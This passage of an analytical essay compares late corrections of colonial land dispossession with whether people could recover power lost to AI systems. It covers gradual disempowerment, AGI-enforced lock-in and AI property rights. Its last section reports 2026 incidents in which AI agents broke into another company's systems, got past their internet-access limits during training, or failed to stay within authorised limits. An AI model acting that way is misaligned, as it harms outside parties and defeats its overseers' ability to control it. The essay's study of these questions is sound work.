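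Coulthard argues that this changed how Canada ruled indigenous peoples but not its reason for doing so, which is that governments and companies want the land. They once got it by excluding or assimilating people, and now get it through settlements in which the state gives some land, money and power to communities it continues to govern. Coulthard adapts Karl Marx's account of how capitalism began, in which states violently drove people off land they had held in common and left them to work for wages. He argues that Canada is still dispossessing indigenous peoples, though it now prefers negotiation to open force.

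Much of the record supports Watson and Coulthard. *Mabo* left British sovereignty and every valid freehold title in place, and *Principles or Skeletons?*, a critique of the High Court's reasoning, calls the decision "containment masquerading as recognition". The Noongar surrendered their native title claims to get their settlement, and Congress extinguished Indian title throughout Alaska in the same act that returned land there.

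But governments have fought recognition harder than one would expect if it simply served their interests. Queensland passed a law to defeat the Meriam, and British Columbia's government plans to repeal its Declaration Act. Coulthard could reply that a government may give up a lot in a concession and still strengthen its hold on the country. That may be true, but then both granting and refusing recognition would fit his theory, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

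A more useful test is whether a people can now stop a project on its land. The Yindjibarndi could not stop an iron-ore mine, but the Tsilhqot'in can keep a gold mine away from Teztan Biny. Coulthard's description therefore fits most of these settlements, but not all.

Lavery (2022) takes a more hopeful view of *Mabo*, arguing that its real revolution was to acknowledge two coexisting bodies of law, and with them the possibility of concurrent sovereignties. Australian courts have not taken that step, and Mason refused to when the Wiradjuri asked him a year later. In a lecture published by James Cook University, an Aboriginal speaker also thought *Mabo* had shown that laws long used to colonise could serve justice. That view is compatible with much of Watson's argument. The Meriam are clearly better off with title to Mer, even though Australia has never shown that it acquired sovereignty there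 with their consent.

### Whether an old injustice can lapse

The New Zealand philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that indigenous peoples are still entitled to everything their ancestors lost. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), he argues that a situation that began unjustly can become just when circumstances change. If that happens, he argues, the current owners no longer wrong anyone by holding the land, so returning it is no longer the right remedy.

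He asks the reader to imagine a dry plain where each group has its own waterhole and there is enough for everyone. One year all the waterholes in the east dry up except group G's. G acquired its waterhole fairly, but it is no longer entitled to keep its neighbours away, because they need the water.

Now suppose that, before the drought, group F had forced its way in and started using G's waterhole out of greed. This was unjust because F had its own water. Once the drought comes, F needs G's water and has a right to share it, so its use of the waterhole becomes just. In a third version, F could have reached another waterhole if it had stayed at home, but its small children would now die on the journey. Waldron thinks G must share with the children too, at least until they can move safely, even though they are there only because of the original wrong.

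In the nineteenth century the British acquired 34 million acres of New Zealand's South Island from the Ngāi Tahu, a Māori tribe, for just over £14,750, and left them 35,000 acres. Waldron accepts that this was unjust. But the country's population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, most New Zealanders live in cities, and new farming methods have made more land productive. He concludes that justice cannot require the same division of land now as it did then. He still thinks apologies are due, and perhaps at least symbolic compensation, but he opposes simply giving titles back. A 2011 summary on the legal blog *Turtle Talk* lists two more of his arguments, that nobody can know where the victims would be now if the injustice had never happened and that entitlements fade over time.

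Caleb Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, replies that changed circumstances may defeat a claim to recover what was taken without defeating a claim to reparation for the wrong. F may have a right to drink during the drought and still owe G for the years when it took the water by force. Waldron also treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question, so their positions are closer than they first appear. But if F owes G for those years, it is not clear why the payment should be only symbolic.

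Paul Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, objects that Waldron has shown only that unjust takings may become just under limited conditions, and he doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets them. The waterhole example gives some reason to agree. Thirst entitles F to drink beside G, but not to own the waterhole and drive G away, which is closer to what the colonists did.

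Need also varies a good deal from case to case. A family in Richmond needs its house, so Waldron's argument gives it fairly strong protection against eviction. The argument is much weaker for vacant Crown land, and it gives no reason to stop the Oneidas from owning shops they bought from willing sellers. In *Cayuga*, American judges went further than Waldron by cancelling a payment by the state that had made the unlawful purchases.

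Western Sahara is a difficult case for Waldron. Many Moroccans have settled there since 1975, and some of their children have known no other home. If the results of an invasion can make the new situation just, an invader has a reason to bring in settlers quickly. Waldron could answer that the children have needs whatever the government's motives were, and that those needs do not give Morocco sovereignty. In a later reply to critics, Waldron denied that supersession is all or nothing. That makes his view more plausible, because a people could lose its claim to a city but keep its claim to the forest outside.

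### Conditions for late correction

The window for correction is the period in which people who lost their land, or their descendants, can still have the wrong recognised and partly put right. Seven conditions seem to have helped make such correction possible.

Late correction depended first on the claimants' survival as peoples. Webber lists this first among the reasons Australians' beliefs changed, since many colonists had justified taking the land by predicting that Aboriginal people would die out. Survival also left witnesses, such as the elders on Mer who could describe the islanders' customs. Colonial officials there had also recorded gardens and land disputes. The Beothuk of Newfoundland had no chance to make a claim. Shanawdithit, the last of them known to the colonists, died in 1829, almost 150 years before *Calder*. Aboriginal Tasmanians did survive, but colonists had killed or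 removed so many of their ancestors that nobody has won a native title claim in Tasmania.

Claimants also needed a court that could rule against the government and have its ruling obeyed. In *Worcester v Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. The state ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson's government did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 people died. On Western Sahara, the International Court could only advise, and Morocco took the territory anyway.

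Anti-discrimination law made a measurable difference in Australia. The Racial Discrimination Act lets native title holders claim compensation for what a state did after October 1975, but they usually get nothing for what it did earlier. The Yolngu had also brought their claim too early, in the *Milirrpum* case of 1971. In Chesterman's view, the Yolngu had law, but "they lacked the right law".

Decolonisation helped more indirectly. It discredited the ranking of peoples and led to the Western Sahara opinion, which Brennan cited. But the General Assembly's 1960 rules treated a territory as a colony only if it was geographically separate from the country ruling it. The rules covered the Sahrawi but not the Wiradjuri or the Tsilhqot'in, who had to rely on the courts of the states that had taken their land.

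A legal system's existing claim to treat people equally also mattered, because judges could hold the system to it. South African law under white rule gave judges little basis for doing this. A 1913 statute barred black people from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7 per cent of the country, and the courts enforced it. Restitution began only after apartheid ended, under a 1994 statute. In 2003 the Constitutional Court held that the Richtersveld community had owned its land, including the minerals, under the community's own law.

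But professing equality is not enough. Justice Reed joined the unanimous US ruling against segregated schools in 1954 and wrote *Tee-Hit-Ton* less than a year later.

Indigenous peoples were small minorities in Australia and Canada, so they needed non-Indigenous allies. Some settlers felt uneasy early on. Webber traces the phrase "this whispering in our hearts" to an 1844 speech by Richard Windeyer, a barrister arguing that Aboriginal people had no right to the land. That unease did little for Aboriginal people until a majority acted on it. In 1967 about nine in ten Australian voters agreed to let the federal parliament make laws for Aboriginal people, and parliament later relied on that power to pass the Native Title Act. Without allies, gains that depend on an ordinary statute are at risk, as First Nations in British Columbia found in October 2026.

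Finally, the correction had to be one the majority could tolerate. In *Sir Ninian Stephen Annual Lecture 2003*, Noel Pearson (2003), an Aboriginal lawyer and land-rights campaigner, describes *Mabo* as a compromise, the first part of which was that nobody could now disturb the titles that settlers had accumulated over two centuries. American judges rejected the Cayugas' claim as too disruptive. What the majority will tolerate also depends on what it gets in return. In the 1950s, the federal government had warned the Supreme Court about the cost of paying for Indian title, but Congress paid Alaska Natives once there was oil to transport.

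It is hard to tell how much each condition contributed because most of them came together in Australia between 1967 and 1992. The comparison between takings before and after October 1975 is the best evidence for a single cause, since the change in the law explains most of the difference in compensation. But it does not show that parliament would have passed the Act without the earlier changes in opinion and international law.

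In Canada, the campaign against the White Paper, *Calder* and the disputes over northern energy all came within a few years of one another. Coulthard treats them as parts of the same shift, and it is hard to tell which of them led the government to negotiate. It is also hard to separate the effect of allies' support from the effect of taking little from other people, because people find it easier to support a change that takes nothing from them. The Voice would have taken nothing from landholders and voters still rejected it, so taking little was not enough.

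Some results that look like late correction may also be due to bargaining power that Indigenous peoples held earlier. American tribes owe much of their authority to treaties they made while the United States still needed their agreement. The Creeks won in *McGirt* because Congress had never cancelled a promise made in the 1830s, while Aboriginal Australians had no such promise to enforce.

The record of lawsuits and settlements also makes late correction look more common than it was, because peoples who died out, or who scattered too widely to act together, brought no claims.

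## Whether people could expect a late correction from AI systems

If AI systems, or the few people who direct them, came to hold most of the power in the world, and everyone else lost land, income or political say, could the descendants of those who lost out get part of it back, as the Tsilhqot'in did 168 years after Britain claimed their country? No such loss has happened, so there is no direct evidence. The colonial cases are evidence of how human institutions have treated people who lost power. Most writing about AI institutions is argument, much of it about systems that nobody has built. The evidence about AI itself concerns the present, mainly whether companies and governments can still stop a system they have made.

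### Who has drawn the colonial comparison

Few writers have compared people's future under AI with the position of colonised peoples, and those who have did so for different purposes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might slowly lose influence, makes the comparison in one paragraph. It observes that many Indigenous artists in North America use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and reach more people than before, while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. It suggests that human culture could end up in the same position beside a culture produced mostly by AI systems. The paper does not discuss land or what Indigenous nations later recovered.

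In *Large Language Models, the 'Doctrine of Discovery' and 'Terra Nullius' Declared Again?*, a column for computing teachers, Clear (2024) applies the comparison to the current question of who has rights over the data behind language models, the systems that run chatbots.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI developers (Mechanize), uses colonial history to work out when a stronger group takes everything from a weaker one. He accepts that the United States took more from Indians than most conquerors take, but thinks the removal of the Cherokee also hurt Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars got worse. Tasmania is his most plausible case of a group benefiting from taking everything. He writes that the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with and gradually died out.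 But Aboriginal Tasmanians survive, and George Arthur, who governed the colony during its war with them, later told London that it had been a mistake not to make a treaty at the start.

### Whether shared law would protect people

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2009 that people should care less about what future robots value than about whether they obey the law. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares preparing for the era of very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs neighbours who respect property. Hanson argues that robots have a reason to uphold the law if they use the same law among themselves as with people, and that in a very rich economy even a small holding would pay for a comfortable life. He made a similar argument in *The Age of Em*, about an economy run by computer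 copies of human minds. A reply published by Econlib (2016) calls that argument "much weaker than it looks".

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) begin with the danger of war between people and AI systems. If the two have different goals, they argue, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (4 instead of 3) or attacks (2 instead of 1). So both attack and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by keeping the peace.

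Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. According to the abstract of the 2024 version, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, this would allow a long series of small trades that gain far more than war would. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5, keeping the peace becomes the best response to a peaceful opponent. Attacking is still the best response to a hostile one, so each side also needs some reason to trust the other.

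Assadi points out that this proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. If they no longer need any, the value of peace to them falls back towards 3. His own argument is meant to work even then. He argues that the rest of the United States could easily seize the roughly one trillion dollars of private and state wealth in Alaska, but every other owner would then fear being next and stop investing. His evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. Industrial output fell by about 80 per cent, though the country was also in a civil war. He concludes that AI systems that own property would spare human owners to keep their own property safe.

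Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for the podcast AXRP in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), objected that AI systems could expropriate everyone who is useless and spare everyone who is useful. Property rights are useful because they get productive people to work and invest, he argued, and that is no reason to protect people who produce nothing. Assadi answered that each AI system will expect newer ones to make it useless too, so none of them would want the useless to be expropriated. He added that if upgrades could keep old AI systems useful for ever, they might do the same for people. Filan doubted this because engineers can inspect and alter an AI system much more easily than a human brain.

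The colonial record is better evidence on this point than the Russian one, and it counts against Assadi. Governments in Australia and North America took most of the indigenous land over several generations, and settlers kept investing because they did not expect to lose their own land. Terra nullius and discovery helped to reassure them, because both ideas denied the property rights of indigenous people, not of settlers. When Chief Justice Stephen held in 1847 that the waste lands of New South Wales had no proprietor but the Crown, he made settlers' titles more secure.

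Assadi could reply that the colonists and the people they dispossessed mostly did not share a legal system, whereas AI systems would develop within ours. He thinks expropriation is most likely if a sharply separate and very powerful society of AI systems suddenly meets human society, and he puts the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. But the Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and a Supreme Court judgment in their favour, and they still lost their country. Assadi blames racist ideology and a government too weak to keep settlers out. That explains the loss, but it also means a shared interest in secure property did not prevent it.

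Even if the argument works, it does more to prevent a loss than to correct one. Rules that keep property secure protect whoever holds it when the dispute begins. In *Mabo* they protected every valid freehold title, and in *Cayuga* American judges cancelled the tribe's award partly out of concern for settled ownership. If AI systems had already acquired most of the land, the same rules would protect them against human claimants.

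People could also lose most of what they own without anyone breaking the law. If AI-run companies outbid farmers for land while wages fell, families would sell one by one at the market price. The Meriam were able to show that the rule against them rested on a false premise, and the Cowichan were able to show that officials had sold their village against the colony's own policy. The grandchildren of a farmer who sold for a fair price would have neither argument. They would have a stronger case if they relied on Waldron's example of a waterhole, in which a group that acquired its water fairly must share it once its neighbours have none.

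### Whether AI systems would inherit moral argument

Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including law reports and the arguments that defeated terra nullius. Assadi thinks most leading models' values are much closer to his own than the average person's are. He bases this on his impression of what the models write, which is weak evidence of how a system with real power would behave.

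There is still a reasonable case for hope. According to Webber, having to justify their decisions helped lead the judges to *Mabo*. An AI system that had to justify its decisions in the same way might reject an indefensible rule much sooner.

Good arguments were available long before anyone powerful acted on them. In 1537, 455 years before *Mabo*, Paul III declared that the Indians must keep their freedom and belongings, but he withdrew the penalties for violating this a year later when the emperor objected. More intelligence would not have helped if the emperor still wanted the land.

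The philosopher William MacAskill gives a further reason for doubt in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). Moral progress has often depended on open debate and on new generations who did not inherit all their parents' views. A ruler who could design the next generation of minds might give them the moral views of the day, and a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also argue, in an earlier essay in the same series, *Convergence and Compromise*, against expecting most people to converge on the right moral view after advanced AI arrives.

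The law might also change. Simon Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, thinks existing legal frameworks can handle near-term gaps in accountability, but that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, may force a shift in how we understand law. Kulveit and colleagues worry that statutes could become too complex for people to follow if AI systems draft and interpret them. Claimants would then depend on AI systems to learn what their rights were.

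### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of this influence as AI systems take over the work, which can happen without anyone planning it.

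People's loss of influence would begin with competition between companies. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI systems can undersell one that does not, so the others follow. Wages shrink, and less of the economy responds to what people want to buy. Governments then draw their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. If AI systems also run the police and the army, human officers can no longer refuse an order, and protest loses much of its force.

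The usual remedies could make people more dependent. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can live without wages, but they need the government more than it needs them. The companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

The paper distinguishes a relative loss from an absolute one. In a relative loss, people might be richer than today but have little say over where the economy goes. In an absolute loss, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some cannot afford necessities. It argues that this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

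The paper's best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This evidence is suggestive, but Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. The rest of the paper is argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

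The colonial record partly supports the paper. According to Webber, American colonists bargained with Indian nations because they needed trade and peace. But some promises outlasted that need, including those that still protected the Creek reservation in 2020. Aboriginal Australians won *Mabo* even though they had no treaty and were a small minority.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people ran the institutions that made these concessions, and that those institutions depended on the votes and work of other people who had come to sympathise. If no institution needed people, no sympathetic majority could have that influence. That seems right to me only in the extreme case where people have also lost the votes and offices they hold today. Before then, rights that people secure while they are still needed could keep protecting them for some time.

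### How rulers could make their goals permanent

Lock-in occurs when an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard ever to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it more exactly in *AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill summarises. How a feature of society will turn out in the long run is really uncertain before it is locked in, and far fewer outcomes have any serious chance afterwards.

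They explain how it could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and builds every police and military robot to obey it. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, in several places so no accident can destroy them all. When later versions learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

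Colonial rulers could not do this. The judges who said that the Crown owned all of Australia died, and later judges read their words differently. MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

He adds other ways power could last. Rulers might live indefinitely, or copy their minds into computers. They could design citizens who approve of them, so they wouldn't need to watch for rebels. A single world power would have no foreign rivals, and once engineers had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset the order. Rulers wouldn't need all of this at the start. A government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

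The mechanism depends on several things that nobody can yet do. Engineers would have to give an AGI exactly the goal they intended and be able to check that the goal hadn't changed. One power would have to dominate the world, or several would have to enforce a treaty by the same means. MacAskill says such events are likely enough to matter, though he is not confident that they will occur. Holden Karnofsky, who also takes the idea seriously, lists it among the weakest points of his own case in *Weak point in “most important century”* and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

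Lock-in could also help people, because the constitution an AGI enforces might include a right to reclaim what was taken and a tribunal to hear claims. MacAskill's dictator could also change his mind, although nobody could force him to.

### Whether the conditions for correction would hold

Seven conditions seem to have helped bring about late correction in the colonial cases. Some would plausibly hold under AI rule, but it is doubtful that the ones that gave claimants power over the other side would.

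A late correction would require people to survive and be able to act together. They would meet both conditions in the milder form of gradual disempowerment, and they would probably have far better records than the Yorta Yorta, whose claim was judged partly against a squatter's memoirs. Under absolute disempowerment, they might not survive.

People seeking a late correction would need a court that could rule against those in power and be obeyed. Georgia ignored the Supreme Court's ruling on the Cherokee in 1832, and a ruler with an automated army could ignore judges at less risk, since no soldier would hesitate to follow orders. An AGI that enforced a constitution might obey a court more reliably than Georgia did, but only if its designers had told it to.

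A law against racial discrimination, such as Australia's, would not help a person whom an AI system treated worse than it treated another AI system. Parliaments could pass a law that did, but its date would matter as much as the date of Australia's law has mattered for native title holders.

Decolonisation brought pressure from outside. Newly independent countries had votes at the United Nations, and their arguments reached Brennan through the Western Sahara opinion. If several powers with different values survived, one of them might support people living under another, but under a single world power there would be nobody outside to do so.

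Of the conditions for a late correction, AI systems seem most likely to inherit a professed belief in equality, because so much of the writing they are trained on expresses it. But applying that belief would be harder for them than it was for Brennan, who could reject the old theory as false because Aboriginal people did have law and property. If AI systems really were much more capable than people, a ranking by ability would be accurate, and human claimants would have to rely on the moral point alone, that greater ability gives nobody a right to take what others have.

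Allies on the stronger side, like the Australian voters of 1967, are the hardest to predict. AI systems might come to sympathise with people, or their designers might prevent it. Sympathy might not be enough, since many people feel sorry for farm animals and still eat them. If a few people directed the AI systems, claimants would need to persuade only those few, but they would also have the most to lose from a correction.

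The powerful would have to be able to tolerate the correction, and on this point people's prospects look better. In an economy many times richer than today's, returning some land and paying everyone a good income might cost a tiny share of output. Congress was generous to Alaska Natives when there was oil to transport. But a low cost does not guarantee that a measure will be accepted, as the Voice referendum showed, and good land might not be cheap if AI systems wanted it for power stations and computers.

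### Where the comparison breaks down

Colonisers and colonised belonged to the same species. They needed the same things, could learn each other's languages and had children together. Indigenous people also became lawyers and scholars in the colonisers' own institutions, and several, such as Noel Pearson and John Borrows, helped shape the law of native title or criticised it. People might never be able to take part in AI institutions in that way if the work were too fast or too complex for them. But an AI system trained on human writing might understand people far better than officials in London understood the Wiradjuri. If a few people remained in charge, the difference of species would matter much less.

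The people of colonial powers also changed over generations. The Australians who voted in 1967 had not taken the land themselves, and could condemn what their ancestors had done without giving up their homes, whereas rulers who never died would have to condemn their own actions. At present, developers replace their leading AI models every few months, much faster than human generations pass, but they choose what each new model is like. This turnover helps correction only as long as people with some reason to correct past wrongs make that choice.

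### Who could still halt AI in 2026

Events in 2026 are evidence that companies can still stop their own AI systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, a rival developer, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

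On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. The company stopped that training run and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

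These pauses show that AI progress can be interrupted, but they are weaker evidence of control. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The pauses were also voluntary, and the companies could choose differently when they have more to lose by pausing. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

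Governments can legislate, but the American government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Competition continued, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's pause, though it restricted access at first.
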